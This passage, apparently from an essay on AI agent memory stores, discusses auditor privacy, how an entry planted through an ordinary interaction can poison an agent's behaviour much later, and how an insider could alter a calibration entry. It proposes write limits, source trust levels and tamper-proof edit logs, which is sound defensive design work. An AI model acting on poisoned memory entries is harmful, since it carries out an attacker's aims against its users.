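Opening a store to auditors also exposes personal data to more people. The summaries that Mullick and Tüzün tested could reduce this exposure, because an auditor would first see only counts and field names, and would ask for the contents only when something looked wrong. But a field name such as "cancer treatment" can reveal personal information even when its value is hidden.

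Finally, as with Otto's notebook, the more closely a system follows its store, the more power it gives to anyone who can write there. Ding and colleagues describe how a harmful entry can arrive in an ordinary interaction and take effect much later, when nobody remembers where it came from and checking the current conversation doesn't help. Designers can limit who may write about which subjects. They can also make each entry keep the trust level of its original source, so that a claim from an unknown website doesn't become more trusted because the agent has summarized it.

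The same applies to people with legitimate access. A manager who wants the valve opened could change the calibration entry, and the system would follow it as readily as a genuine correction. The store should therefore log overseers' edits like any others, and the people who audit the log should not be able to change it.
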